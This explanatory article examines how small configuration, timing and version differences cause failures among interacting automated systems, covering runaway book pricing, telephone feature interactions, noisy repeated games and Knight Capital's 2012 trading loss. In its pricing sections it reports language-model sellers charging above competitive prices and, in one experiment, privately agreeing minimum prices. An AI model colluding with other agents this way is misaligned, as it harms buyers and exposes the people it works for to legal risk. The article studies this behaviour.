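# How small deployment differences cause unintended behaviour in interacting automated systems

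## What does it mean for connected systems to go wrong through a small difference?

Many automated systems act on one another's output. Pricing programs read the prices of competing programs, trading programs respond to each other's orders, and software built on large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) passes messages and tasks to other such software. Each system can do what its owner intended while the combination does something nobody wanted. Whether that happens can depend on a minor detail, such as a single numerical setting or a delay of a few seconds. Telephone engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, and it has since appeared in web software, home automation and groups of AI agents.

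A bookselling case from 2011 shows the mechanism in a simple form. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), the biologist Michael Eisen describes how a colleague went to Amazon to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 textbook then out of print. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Both new copies were more expensive the next day, so Eisen began to track their prices. Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. On 18 April the more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93. Profnath then noticed, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), and on 19 April its price fell to $106.23. Bordeebook's price soon fell to $134.97, which was again 1.270589 times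 profnath's.

Eisen inferred the two rules from the prices alone and guessed at the sellers' motives. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to undercut the other sellers by a few cents. Eisen thinks bordeebook had no copy. It had a better feedback record, so it could advertise the book at a markup, wait for an order, and then buy profnath's copy to fill it. If he is right, both rules made commercial sense.

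### Loop gain

The two programs formed a feedback loop, in which a system's output passes through other systems and returns as its own input. The loop gain is the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a signal. Here it is 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268.

Suppose bordeebook starts at $100. Profnath then sets its price at $99.83, and bordeebook raises its own to $126.84. After the next round, bordeebook charges $160.89. Its price after *n* rounds is 100 × 1.268429ⁿ dollars, which is $1,078 after ten rounds, about $1.35 million after forty, and $23.4 million after fifty-two. At one round a day, that takes less than eight weeks. The same growth rate also fits the prices that Eisen recorded. Bordeebook's copy must have cost about $2,198,177 on the day of the discovery, and ten more rounds at that rate bring it within $100 of the actual peak.

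A loop grows when its gain is above 1 and dies out when its gain is below 1. With profnath's multiplier fixed at 0.9983, the gain is above 1 whenever bordeebook's multiplier is above 1 ÷ 0.9983, or about 1.0017.

| Bordeebook's markup | Loop gain | A $100 price after 52 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.270589 (actual) | 1.2684 | about $23.4 million |
| 1.10 | 1.0981 | about $13,000 |
| 1.01 | 1.0083 | about $154 |
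| 1.0017 | just under 1 | $99.98 |
| 1.00 | 0.9983 | about $91.50 |

Below the threshold, the same two programs are stable in the sense that no price runs away, though prices drift slowly down until they reach one seller's minimum. Just above the threshold, prices rise very slowly. At a markup of 1.002, a price would take more than six years of daily rounds to double. Whether prices rise or fall depends on which side of the threshold the markup is on, and how fast they move depends on how far the markup is from it. Bordeebook's 27 per cent markup was far above the threshold, so a tiny difference in the markup did not decide the outcome in this case.

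The small thing was an omission. Neither program had what Eisen calls a "sanity check", and an upper limit on the price in either one would have ended the climb. Nor would an ordinary test have exposed the gap. Against a competitor whose price stays put, bordeebook's rule produces a single price 27 per cent higher and then stops. The spiral needs a competitor that responds. (Both sellers apparently used fixed multipliers, unlike pricing algorithms that learn from their results.)

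### Agents and their configuration

Each pricing program was an agent in the broad sense of a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them without a person approving each step. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, in which an AI agent must make adaptive decisions instead of following a set plan. This would exclude the booksellers' programs. A language-model agent, whose decisions come from a large language model connected to tools, memory and messaging, meets both definitions.

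A system's configuration is the settings, prompts, permissions and connections that someone chooses when installing it, as distinct from its code. Bordeebook's multiplier of 1.270589 was probably a configuration setting. A deployment difference is any difference between the system as designed or tested and the system as it runs, whether in settings, timing, code version or surroundings. For example, if a program is tested against a static competitor and then runs against a live one, that is a deployment difference, even though nothing inside the program has changed.

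### Implementation errors and interaction failures

An implementation error is a point where a running system departs from its own design, as would have happened if bordeebook's owner had meant to enter 1.027 but typed 1.27. An interaction failure is an unwanted outcome that arises between systems and that none of them produces alone. Judging by the prices, the case of the book about flies was an interaction failure, since both programs multiplied correctly every day. An engineer can find an implementation error by checking one program against its specification, but every program involved in an interaction failure will pass that check.

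Reid and colleagues state as a principle that making each AI agent safe does not guarantee that a group of them will be safe. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* reports a similar argument from researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems, who add that minor changes in one agent's behaviour can spread through a network and alter the outcome. Their two detailed examples, a smart electricity grid and a welfare system, are hypothetical. They make the mechanism plausible but do not show how often it occurs.

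A system can fail even when engineers have verified its parts. Rushby's *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides from the research institute SRI International, describes two ways this can happen. In the first, engineers prove that components A and B together deliver some property P, and that A and C together deliver Q. When all three run at once, some behaviour of C that nobody considered disturbs the exchange between A and B, so P fails although A and B are both behaving correctly. In the second, engineers verify every requirement on their list, but the system violates one they never listed, such as "Do not offer a textbook for a million dollars".

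The two kinds of fault can also combine, as in Rushby's first route. C's overlooked behaviour may well be a breakdown, an ordinary implementation error, but the damage appears between A and B.

Whether a fault counts as an implementation error depends on what the specification contains. If bordeebook's specification had included a maximum price, the same program with the same output would have had an implementation error. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) argues that this is even harder to decide for machine-learned components, because nobody has a specification that settles, for every input, whether the output is correct. The paper contrasts a tax calculator with a program that writes captions for photographs. If the tax calculator reports the wrong deduction, an engineer can trace the mistake to one module, and repairing that module never makes the whole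 program less correct.

The captioning program that Besmira Nushi and colleagues studied in 2017 had three learned parts. A detector listed the objects in a picture with a confidence score for each, a language model composed 500 plausible sentences from the list, and a ranker picked one. For one photograph, the program produced "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", though the photograph contained no computer. The researchers then corrected the detector's output by hand, deleting "computer" and giving every object really present full confidence. The caption got worse, now describing a person, also absent from the picture, who wore glasses and held the teddy bear. Kästner and colleagues suggest that the extra weight on "glasses" favoured sentences containing that word, and that the language model added a person as a likelier wearer than a bear, though they concede that a causal explanation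 is hard to give. A single picture can't establish how common the effect is, but this one shows that removing an implementation error can bring out an interaction failure.

### Feature interaction in telephone networks

Telephone engineers called such clashes "feature interactions" long before anyone connected language models to each other. A feature is a function added to the basic telephone service, and Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, traces features back to the computer-controlled switches of the 1960s. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) explain in *Feature Interaction* that different developers usually add features at different times and test each in isolation.

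In the standard example, one telephone subscriber has both call waiting and call forwarding when busy. If a second caller rings while the subscriber is on the phone, call waiting should alert the subscriber, and call forwarding should send the caller to another number. The network can't do both, so one feature must fail. BT's CallMinder, a messaging service that took calls from busy lines, had this conflict with Call Waiting, according to a patent document held by the European Patent Office.

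Cases with two subscribers are harder to spot. Calder and colleagues describe a subscriber, A, whose phone blocks outgoing calls to C. A calls B, whose line is busy and forwards the call to C. Connecting the call defeats A's screening, and blocking it defeats B's forwarding. The two features may sit in different parts of the network, and the subscribers may not know each other's settings.

By the late 1980s, feature interactions were a crisis for the telephone industry, according to Dagstuhl's *Feature Interactions* (2014), the record of a computer-science seminar. Much of the trouble was that the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty form over a million. The most successful remedy was to build the network so that features take effect one after another under a general rule. This works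 for telephony because a call passes along a mostly serial connection. *Feature Interactions* notes that systems whose parts run in parallel, such as the software in cars, lack this serial structure.

Zave insists, against most of the literature, that not every interaction is a fault. Sometimes the same settings are right in one office and wrong in another. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is sitting at Carol's desk, Alice's calls should go on to Carol's phone. If instead Bob is on holiday, Carol is his secretary, and Alice is borrowing his office, her calls should stop at Bob's phone, even though the network's data are the same as in the first case.

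### Settings, timing and code version

Zave's list of bad interactions also contains plain examples of the small differences that can tip a working combination into failure.

The small difference can be a setting. An office worker signs up for a service that forwards calls to wherever she is, and her office number now points to that service. Everything works while she is travelling. When her entry in the service's data changes to "in the office", the service forwards each call to her office number, which forwards it back to the service, so the call loops. The order in which programs run is also a setting. Kästner and colleagues describe two add-ons for the blogging software WordPress, one that acts on the marker "[:weather:]" and one that turns ":]" into a smiling face. If the smiley add-on runs first, it replaces the last two characters of the weather marker and mangles the post. Similar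 faults still occur in current AI software. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists, among its categories of reported problems, agents created without the configuration they need and settings that do not pass correctly from one component to another.

Differences in timing can produce a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. In Zave's example, a conference system phones a participant whose number has a feature that searches for her at several places while playing a recording that asks the caller to wait. The conference system treats the recording as a human answer and asks for a PIN. If the search ends before the request for the PIN expires, she joins the meeting. Otherwise, the line goes dead before she can pick up. Identical timing can also cause a failure. In another of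 Zave's cases, two colleagues, each on the phone, both activate a feature that will connect them as soon as both lines are free. When the lines become free, both copies of the feature try to seize both phones at the same moment, both fail, and both set a timer and try again together. This can repeat indefinitely even though both phones are idle. If one timer were sufficiently longer than the other, the first copy to try would presumably succeed.

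A difference in code version arises when old and new software interact. Zave's call-waiting feature, written when all calls were voice calls, interrupts every channel of the call it puts on hold. After the company introduces video calls, an incoming voice call should silence only the sound, but the unchanged feature cuts the picture as well. Copies of one program can also differ in version, as they did in 2012 when the trading firm Knight Capital left old code on one of its servers.

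### When a failure is emergent

Writers on these failures often call them emergent. Strictly, the word means that the whole has a property its parts lack, as a gas has a temperature and a single atom does not. Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, uses the word more loosely, for behaviour that is hard to predict from the behaviour of the components. The trouble with this usage is that it describes the observer's knowledge as much as the system, so a failure stops being emergent once somebody understands it.

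Rushby calls a property of the whole "resultant" when it follows straightforwardly from the parts. He asks whether software failures are emergent or just unexpected, and answers "Probably the latter", although he allows that it may help to treat them as a separate kind in sufficiently complicated systems. By his standard, the price of the fly book was resultant. Neither program alone produces a price that rises for weeks, but a single multiplication is enough to predict the rise.

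Research on language models also uses "emergence" for abilities that large models have and smaller ones lack. This use concerns the growth of a single model, not the connection of several, and it is disputed. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, consider emergent intelligence unproven in these models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that a sudden jump on a graph is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the sense that the physicist Philip Anderson gave it in 1972. The same caution applies to connected systems, because a loop gain that rises gradually past 1 changes the outcome abruptly without anything mysterious happening.

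A better candidate for the word comes from an experiment by Ariel Flint, Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues, which Quadir describes for City St George's, University of London. Randomly paired language-model agents each picked one of two words and earned a reward when they matched. Each agent saw only its own recent rounds and had no information that it belonged to a group. Agents built on Meta's Llama 3.1 model, offered "straight" and "gay", individually preferred "straight". Groups of them settled on "gay", but only when the group had at least six agents. The model and task stayed the same, so the deployment difference was the number of copies. The group's preference was the opposite of every member's, which makes it a property of the group in the strict sense, and no test of one agent, or of five, would have revealed it. The effect is not beyond explanation, though, because the team has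 a theory from statistical physics that predicts what very large groups will do. The researchers limit their claim to a deliberately simple game played by copies of a single model at a time, and leave mixed groups and realistic networks to further work.

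## How can one error or a change of timing alter repeated dealings?

When two systems deal with each other many times, each can base its next move on what the other did last. This makes cooperation possible between parties whose interests conflict, but it also lets a single mistake keep affecting later moves. Researchers usually study the problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. With the standard payoffs, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators.

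Repetition changes this, because a player can answer a defection in the next round. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If two such players make no mistakes, they always cooperate and each earn 3 points a round.

### A mistake between two tit-for-tat players

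Suppose player A means to cooperate in round 10 but defects by mistake. In round 11, B copies that defection, while A copies B's cooperation. The roles swap in round 12, and the players keep taking turns to defect. Each earns 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5. Both follow their rule correctly after round 10, so an engineer who inspected either program in round 50 would find nothing wrong.

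Only a second mistake can end the alternation. If the player due to defect cooperates instead, both go back to cooperating. If the player due to cooperate defects instead, the result is worse, because both players then keep defecting, for 1 point each a round, until another mistake starts a new alternation.

To calculate the long-run average score, suppose that each move comes out wrong with a fixed probability *e*, independently of every other move. A round has four possible outcomes: both players cooperate, both defect, only A defects, or only B defects. Under tit-for-tat, each player copies the other's last move, so each outcome leads to a different intended outcome in the next round. Errors then flip each move with the same probability in either direction, so if the four outcomes are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next. As long as *e* is above 0 and below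 1, any outcome can follow any other, so the probabilities approach this even split from any starting point. A player's average score is then (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) ÷ 4, or 2.25 points.

The error rate does not appear in this result. It affects only how long the decline takes. In round *t*, a player's expected score is 2.25 + (1 − 2*e*)ᵗ − 0.25(1 − 2*e*)²ᵗ, which gives these values:

| Chance that a move goes wrong | Average wait for the first error | Expected score in round 10 | In round 100 | In round 1,000 |
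|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.1% | 500 rounds | 2.99 | 2.90 | 2.38 |
| 1% | 50 rounds | 2.90 | 2.38 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 5 rounds | 2.35 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

If two tit-for-tat players each make an error on 1 per cent of their moves, a ten-round test will contain no errors about 82 per cent of the time, and the pair will look reliable. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit-for-tat nevertheless deteriorates drastically in the long run at any error rate above zero, however small.

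The figure of 2.25 depends on the kind of error. If mistakes only turn cooperation into defection, as when a server fails to deliver something it promised, the players eventually reach mutual defection and stay there, so the average falls to 1. If both players always err at the same time, they switch between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the average is 2.

Simultaneous failures are a realistic worry for copies of one language model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. This was a shared choice rather than a random error, but it casts doubt on any calculation that treats the agents' failures as independent.

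### Generosity and contrition

Molander also found that a player can remedy this without inviting exploitation by adding some unconditional generosity, which means sometimes cooperating even after the other player has defected.

How much generosity is safe depends on the payoffs. Suppose a player forgives each defection with probability *q*. An opponent who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points at first by earning 5 instead of 3, but loses 3 points in the next round with probability 1 − *q*. The opponent does not gain on average if 3(1 − *q*) is at least 2, so *q* can be at most one third. An opponent who always defects earns an average of 1 + 4*q* points a round, which is below 3 if *q* is below one half. One third is the stricter limit, so at these payoffs a player can safely forgive about one defection in three.

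Forgiving some defections removes nearly all the damage from errors. With 1 per cent errors, two players who each forgive a third of defections average about 2.97 points a round in the long run, compared with 2.25 for strict tit-for-tat. If they forgive only one defection in ten, they still average about 2.91.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund arrived at the same degree of forgiveness in 1992 by simulating a population in which many strategies competed and errors occurred. Strategies close to constant defection dominated at first. Strategies close to tit-for-tat then displaced them, and much later a strategy that forgave about a third of defections replaced all the others. Strict retaliation apparently helped eliminate defectors, but it did more harm than good among cooperators.

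A second remedy is contrition, in which a player who has defected by mistake accepts the other's retaliation and continues to cooperate. If A errs in round 10, B retaliates in round 11 while A cooperates, and both cooperate from round 12. Two generous players recover less predictably. After an error, there are on average three rounds in which only one of them defects, counting the error itself, and sometimes many more.

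Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared these repairs in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using tournaments, simulations and theory. Generosity was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, contrition was even more effective at quickly restoring cooperation. They also examined Pavlov, a strategy that changes its move whenever its last payoff was low. Two Pavlov players recover from an error by both defecting once and then both cooperating, but Pavlov is easy to exploit at these payoffs. Against a player who always defects, it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector averages 3 points a round, as much as a cooperative partner would.

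Wu and Axelrod study errors in carrying out a choice. Contrition suits these errors because the player at fault can tell what happened. In a network, the error may instead occur between the players. If A sends a cooperative message and the network loses it, A has no reason to regard B's retaliation as deserved, so contrition is not triggered. Generosity still works because it does not require anyone to know who caused the error. Designers of connected software therefore have some reason to prefer generosity, even though it restores cooperation more slowly when the fault is clear.

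### Moving together or in turn

The calculation above assumes that both players move at the same moment. If they take turns playing tit-for-tat and A defects by mistake, B copies the defection, A then copies B, and both defect until the next error. They lose more points than they would by alternating between cooperation and defection, as they do when they move simultaneously. With a 1 per cent error rate, the long-run average is almost exactly 2 points a round instead of 2.25, although the payoffs, strategy and error rate are the same.

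Taking turns does not generally destroy cooperation. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) analysed games in which players alternate and simulated how strategies evolve in them. Mutual cooperation still evolved for a wide range of parameter values, including when turns were irregular or players had longer memories.

A longer-running dispute about timing concerns large populations. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated players on a grid. Each played the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours and then adopted the strategy of the highest scorer nearby. The players had no memory, yet cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely in shifting patterns. All the players updated simultaneously. Huberman and Glance objected in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993) that natural societies seldom have a clock that makes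 everyone act at once.

A rerun of Nowak and May's simulation began with a single defector at the centre of a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators. When the players updated together, the same intricate pattern appeared that Nowak and May had found, but when they updated one at a time, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations. The same collapse followed whenever the one-at-a-time version started with at least one defector. The average rate of updating was equal in both versions, so the difference came from the schedule alone.

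Delaying the players' information partly reversed the effect. When players updated one at a time but relied on out-of-date scores, more of them cooperated in the end, and longer delays preserved more cooperation.

Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that cooperation could persist under many conditions, including when players update one at a time. Grilo and Correia (2008), in *The Influence of Asynchronous Dynamics in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, accept this but point out that the reply showed its results as pictures of the grid, which makes the size of the effect hard to judge.

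Grilo and Correia simulated 2,500 players in about 7,000 combinations of network, payoff, copying rule and share of players updating in each step, and ran each combination thirty times. In the great majority, cooperation became more common as fewer players updated together. It became less common only when players almost always copied their most successful neighbour, the rule Huberman and Glance had used. Grilo and Correia think that rule is unrealistic, because noise and misjudgement often prevent anyone from picking the best example to follow. Huberman and Glance were therefore right about the model they tested, but their result does not extend to most others.

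The size of the effect varied too. In most conditions, changing the share of players who update together by a tenth moved the level of cooperation by no more than a tenth. In some cases, however, nobody cooperated when all players updated simultaneously, but cooperation appeared as soon as a few fell out of step. Grilo and Correia (2011) again found mostly smooth changes, with some exceptions, and concluded that the models' sensitivity to timing depends largely on whether players can make irrational decisions. In the 2008 study, it mattered little whether players updated at random moments or on a fixed cycle. An engineer who tests agents in lockstep rounds could therefore get a misleading result in either direction, but more often the schedule will make only a modest difference.

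### Pricing programs that learn by trial and error

Competing sellers play a version of the same game, in which cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting a rival. Here, successful cooperation is the unwanted outcome, because buyers pay the higher prices. The programs behind the runaway price of the fly book applied fixed rules, but other pricing programs adjust their behaviour based on the profits they earn.

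Much of the research on such programs uses Q-learning, a method of learning from trial and error. The program keeps a table with an estimate of what each price is worth in each situation, where the situation might be the prices that both sellers charged in the last round. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. After each round, it revises the estimate for the price it has just charged:

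new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how strongly the latest result counts, and δ sets the weight of future profits.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that two or more programs of this kind can reach prices above the competitive level without being instructed to. When the programs had enough time to learn, they answered a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, then gradually raised prices again, as a cartel might punish a member that undercuts the others. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) calls the study seminal but gives two reasons why many economists doubted its practical importance. The programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them.

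The outcome also depends on details of the learning rule. Suppose two programs face the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, and both charge a high price and earn 3 each. Both once charged a low price at the same time, so both estimate its value at 1. They ignore future profits. Under the ordinary rule, a program's estimate for the low price stays at 1 until it tries that price again, so both keep charging the high price. If α is 0.1, a program would have to try the low price seven times while its rival charged the high price, earning 5 each time, before its estimate passed 3.

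If each program also calculates what the low price would have earned in the last round, its estimate for that price rises every round, because the low price would earn 5 against a high-priced rival. The estimate passes 3 after seven rounds without either program trying the low price, and both then switch to it. They stay there because the high price would earn nothing against a low-priced rival.

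In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (2023), John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that programs that learned only from the price they had charged could settle close to the monopoly price, while programs that also evaluated alternative prices moved towards competitive prices. A programmer might choose either method for reasons unrelated to competitors. According to Fish and colleagues, the study also found that telling the programs only that lower prices increase sales can change the outcome substantially.

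Prices can also rise because one seller reacts faster than another. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 12 units a day, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's. If they set prices simultaneously, both charge $4 and earn $32 a day. If one can reprice after seeing the other's price, the slower seller has a reason to charge more, because it knows the faster one will then raise its price too. The slower seller charges $4.29 and earns $32.14, while the faster one charges $4.07 and earns $33.15. Customers of both pay more, although each seller is only maximising its own profit. A single owner of both shops would charge $6. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2021), Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay likewise found that unequal repricing speeds can raise prices without collusion.

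### The wording of a pricing prompt

Large language models don't need the long training period because they are already trained. Fish and colleagues tested whether these models would also price above the competitive level. Two simulated sellers each used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the experiment began in December 2023, to set their prices. In each of a run's 300 rounds, both agents set a price and then received both prices along with their own sales and profit. Each agent's prompt contained up to 100 rounds of history and the notes it had written for itself in the previous round. The agents could not exchange messages, and they were not told how demand worked or that the competitor was a program.

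Every agent's main instruction was to maximise the user's long-run profit. The prompts differed only in how their opening paragraph ended. One version, the profit wording, told the agent not to take actions that undermine profitability. The other, the undercutting wording, invited risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Each version had 21 runs.

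With the product's cost set at 1, the competitive price in this market is 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. Neither group of agents had been asked to avoid competition, but both charged more than the competitive price on average. Agents with the undercutting wording averaged 1.69 over the last fifty rounds, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Agents with the profit wording charged substantially more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and their combined profits came close to the highest possible.

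The experiment doesn't identify which phrase was responsible, since the two endings differ in several ways. Agents with the profit wording already knew that lower prices sell more, since they consistently said so when Fish and colleagues asked them about undercutting a competitor. Putting this fact in the prompt seems to have changed how much weight agents gave it in their plans more than it changed what they knew.

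Those plans offer some evidence of the mechanism. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. Most of these were about avoiding one, and agents with the profit wording wrote more of them. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned to early rounds of the completed runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set the price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by 0.039, about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Each trial also erased the agent's other notes, which could have shifted prices by itself. But the erasure was the same in both sets of trials and prices moved in opposite directions, so the content of the sentences must have made a difference.

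The agents' reactions to each other can be read as a feedback loop. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depended on both prices in the previous round. With the profit wording, a rise of one dollar in the agent's own price carried over as 48 cents, and a rise of one dollar in the rival's price as 10 cents. If both prices rise by a dollar, about 59 cents of the rise remain after one round. With the undercutting wording, the figure is about 30 cents. Both are well below 1, so disturbances die out, unlike those between the two booksellers. The wording affected the level at which prices settled and how long a disturbance lasted. (These are statistical associations, and for the undercutting wording the response to the rival is hard to distinguish from zero.)

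Some changes to the set-up made little difference. Random shocks to demand left the gap between the two wordings intact. Fish and colleagues also added to the undercutting wording that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. In economic theory, threats of future retaliation should matter less to a seller that cares less about the future. But the average price in twelve runs was 1.685, against 1.689 without the addition, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often than before. The researchers speculate that any mention of the future, even one that plays down its importance, leads the model to write more about it.

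A change in the other seller's prompt mattered more. When an agent with the profit wording faced one with the undercutting wording, both still priced above the competitive level, but the agent with the profit wording charged less than it did against a copy of itself and earned less than its rival. A merchant who tests a prompt against one kind of competitor may therefore see different prices once the competitor changes its prompt.

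Wording had a comparable effect in a series of two-bidder auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. One prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other included a reminder that higher bids win more often, both of which are true. Agents with the reminder about payments earned an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 per cent for agents with the reminder about winning, though each figure comes from only twelve runs.

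Because GPT-4 is now an old model, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the profit wording for both sellers. The average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive 1.47. Profits averaged 27.19 per seller, no longer close to the monopoly level of 33.75 but above the competitive level of 22.29. The rerun did not include the undercutting wording, so it does not show whether a few words in the prompt still make a large difference. In follow-up work in 2025, the team found the same tendency to price high, to varying degrees, in several other models, including some from Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini families.

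### Sellers with a private channel

Agents can collude even in markets with more than two sellers, where coordination should be harder. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game, each with the same wholesale price and the goal of maximising its own profit. In one version, the agents had a private channel and began to collude almost immediately. In round 1, one agent wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would cover which niche. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

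Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic also describes this as collusion, but the evidence is weaker than the written agreement. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under perfect competition, so matching counts as collusion only if the shared price is well above cost, and Anthropic does not give the price. Fish and colleagues offer stronger evidence of coordination without messages, because they compared the agents' prices with a calculated competitive level.

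Removing a message channel prevents an explicit agreement but may not restore competition. Adding one can make matters worse. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

All these markets are much simpler than real ones. The agents in the main GPT-4 experiment sold similar products at a known and constant cost, with a fixed number of rounds and no new competitors. In Anthropic's game, an agent could tell the others that they all paid the same wholesale price, but real sellers rarely know what their competitors pay. Anthropic also expects deployed agents to vary more in their behaviour, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude. Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers different prompts, which tests only a small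 part of that variety.

Evidence from real markets is indirect. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use generative AI in pricing, but this does not show that any of them charges more as a result. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang and colleagues, in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Weaker competition could explain this, but so could programs that better estimate what each customer will pay.

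## What do failures in trading and cloud systems show?

The experiments on repeated games and pricing agents changed one condition at a time and measured the effect. Nobody can rerun a real market or data centre that way, but regulators and companies have reconstructed some of the largest failures almost second by second. Their reports describe one server without new code at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, one setting on a selling program in the "flash crash" of 2010, and one delayed process at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2025. The evidence that the small difference determined the outcome is strong for Knight and AWS but weaker for the flash crash.

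### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, received orders from elsewhere in the firm and sent them on to exchanges, often as a series of smaller orders. In the summer of 2012, Knight wrote new code for the router so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors that would open on 1 August.

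*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) contains the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but had left on the servers. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker sent with an order. "Yes" had once switched on Power Peg and would now switch on the new function.

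By 2012, Power Peg no longer worked properly. While it was in use, a counter added up the shares traded for each customer's order and stopped the router once the order was complete. The counter served as Power Peg's termination condition, the rule that determines when an agent's task is finished. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router bought 100 at a time, Power Peg would originally have sent ten small orders and stopped, but after the change it would keep sending them.

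Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work because Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff automated emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. The missed server had caused the messages, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

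When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag still had its old meaning and triggered Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not send this information to the router.

Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to run Power Peg as well. Rolling back, often a sensible response to a faulty release, failed here because incoming orders still carried a flag set to "yes", which the old code misread.

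In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 per order. The trades covered more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million. The fault also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades, and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

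Knight had several controls in place, but they could not stop the orders. The account where the unexplained trades collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block trading. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Another control capped order prices but did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

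The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, less than 3 per cent of what the fault had cost. The case was the agency's first under a 2010 rule that requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to control the risks of that access.

### Reused flags and dormant code

Missing a server would not have been enough to cause this loss. Several earlier decisions also had to be in place, and a different choice at any of these points would probably have prevented the runaway orders:

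| What Knight could have done | Likely result on the missed server |
|---|---|
| Deleted Power Peg after 2003 | No old function to run, so the new orders fail or go out in the ordinary way |
| Retested Power Peg in 2005 and repaired the counter | Power Peg runs, but stops when each order is complete |
| Given the new function its own flag | The old code does not recognise the flag, so Power Peg stays off |
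| Checked all eight servers in July | The technician installs the missing code before 1 August |

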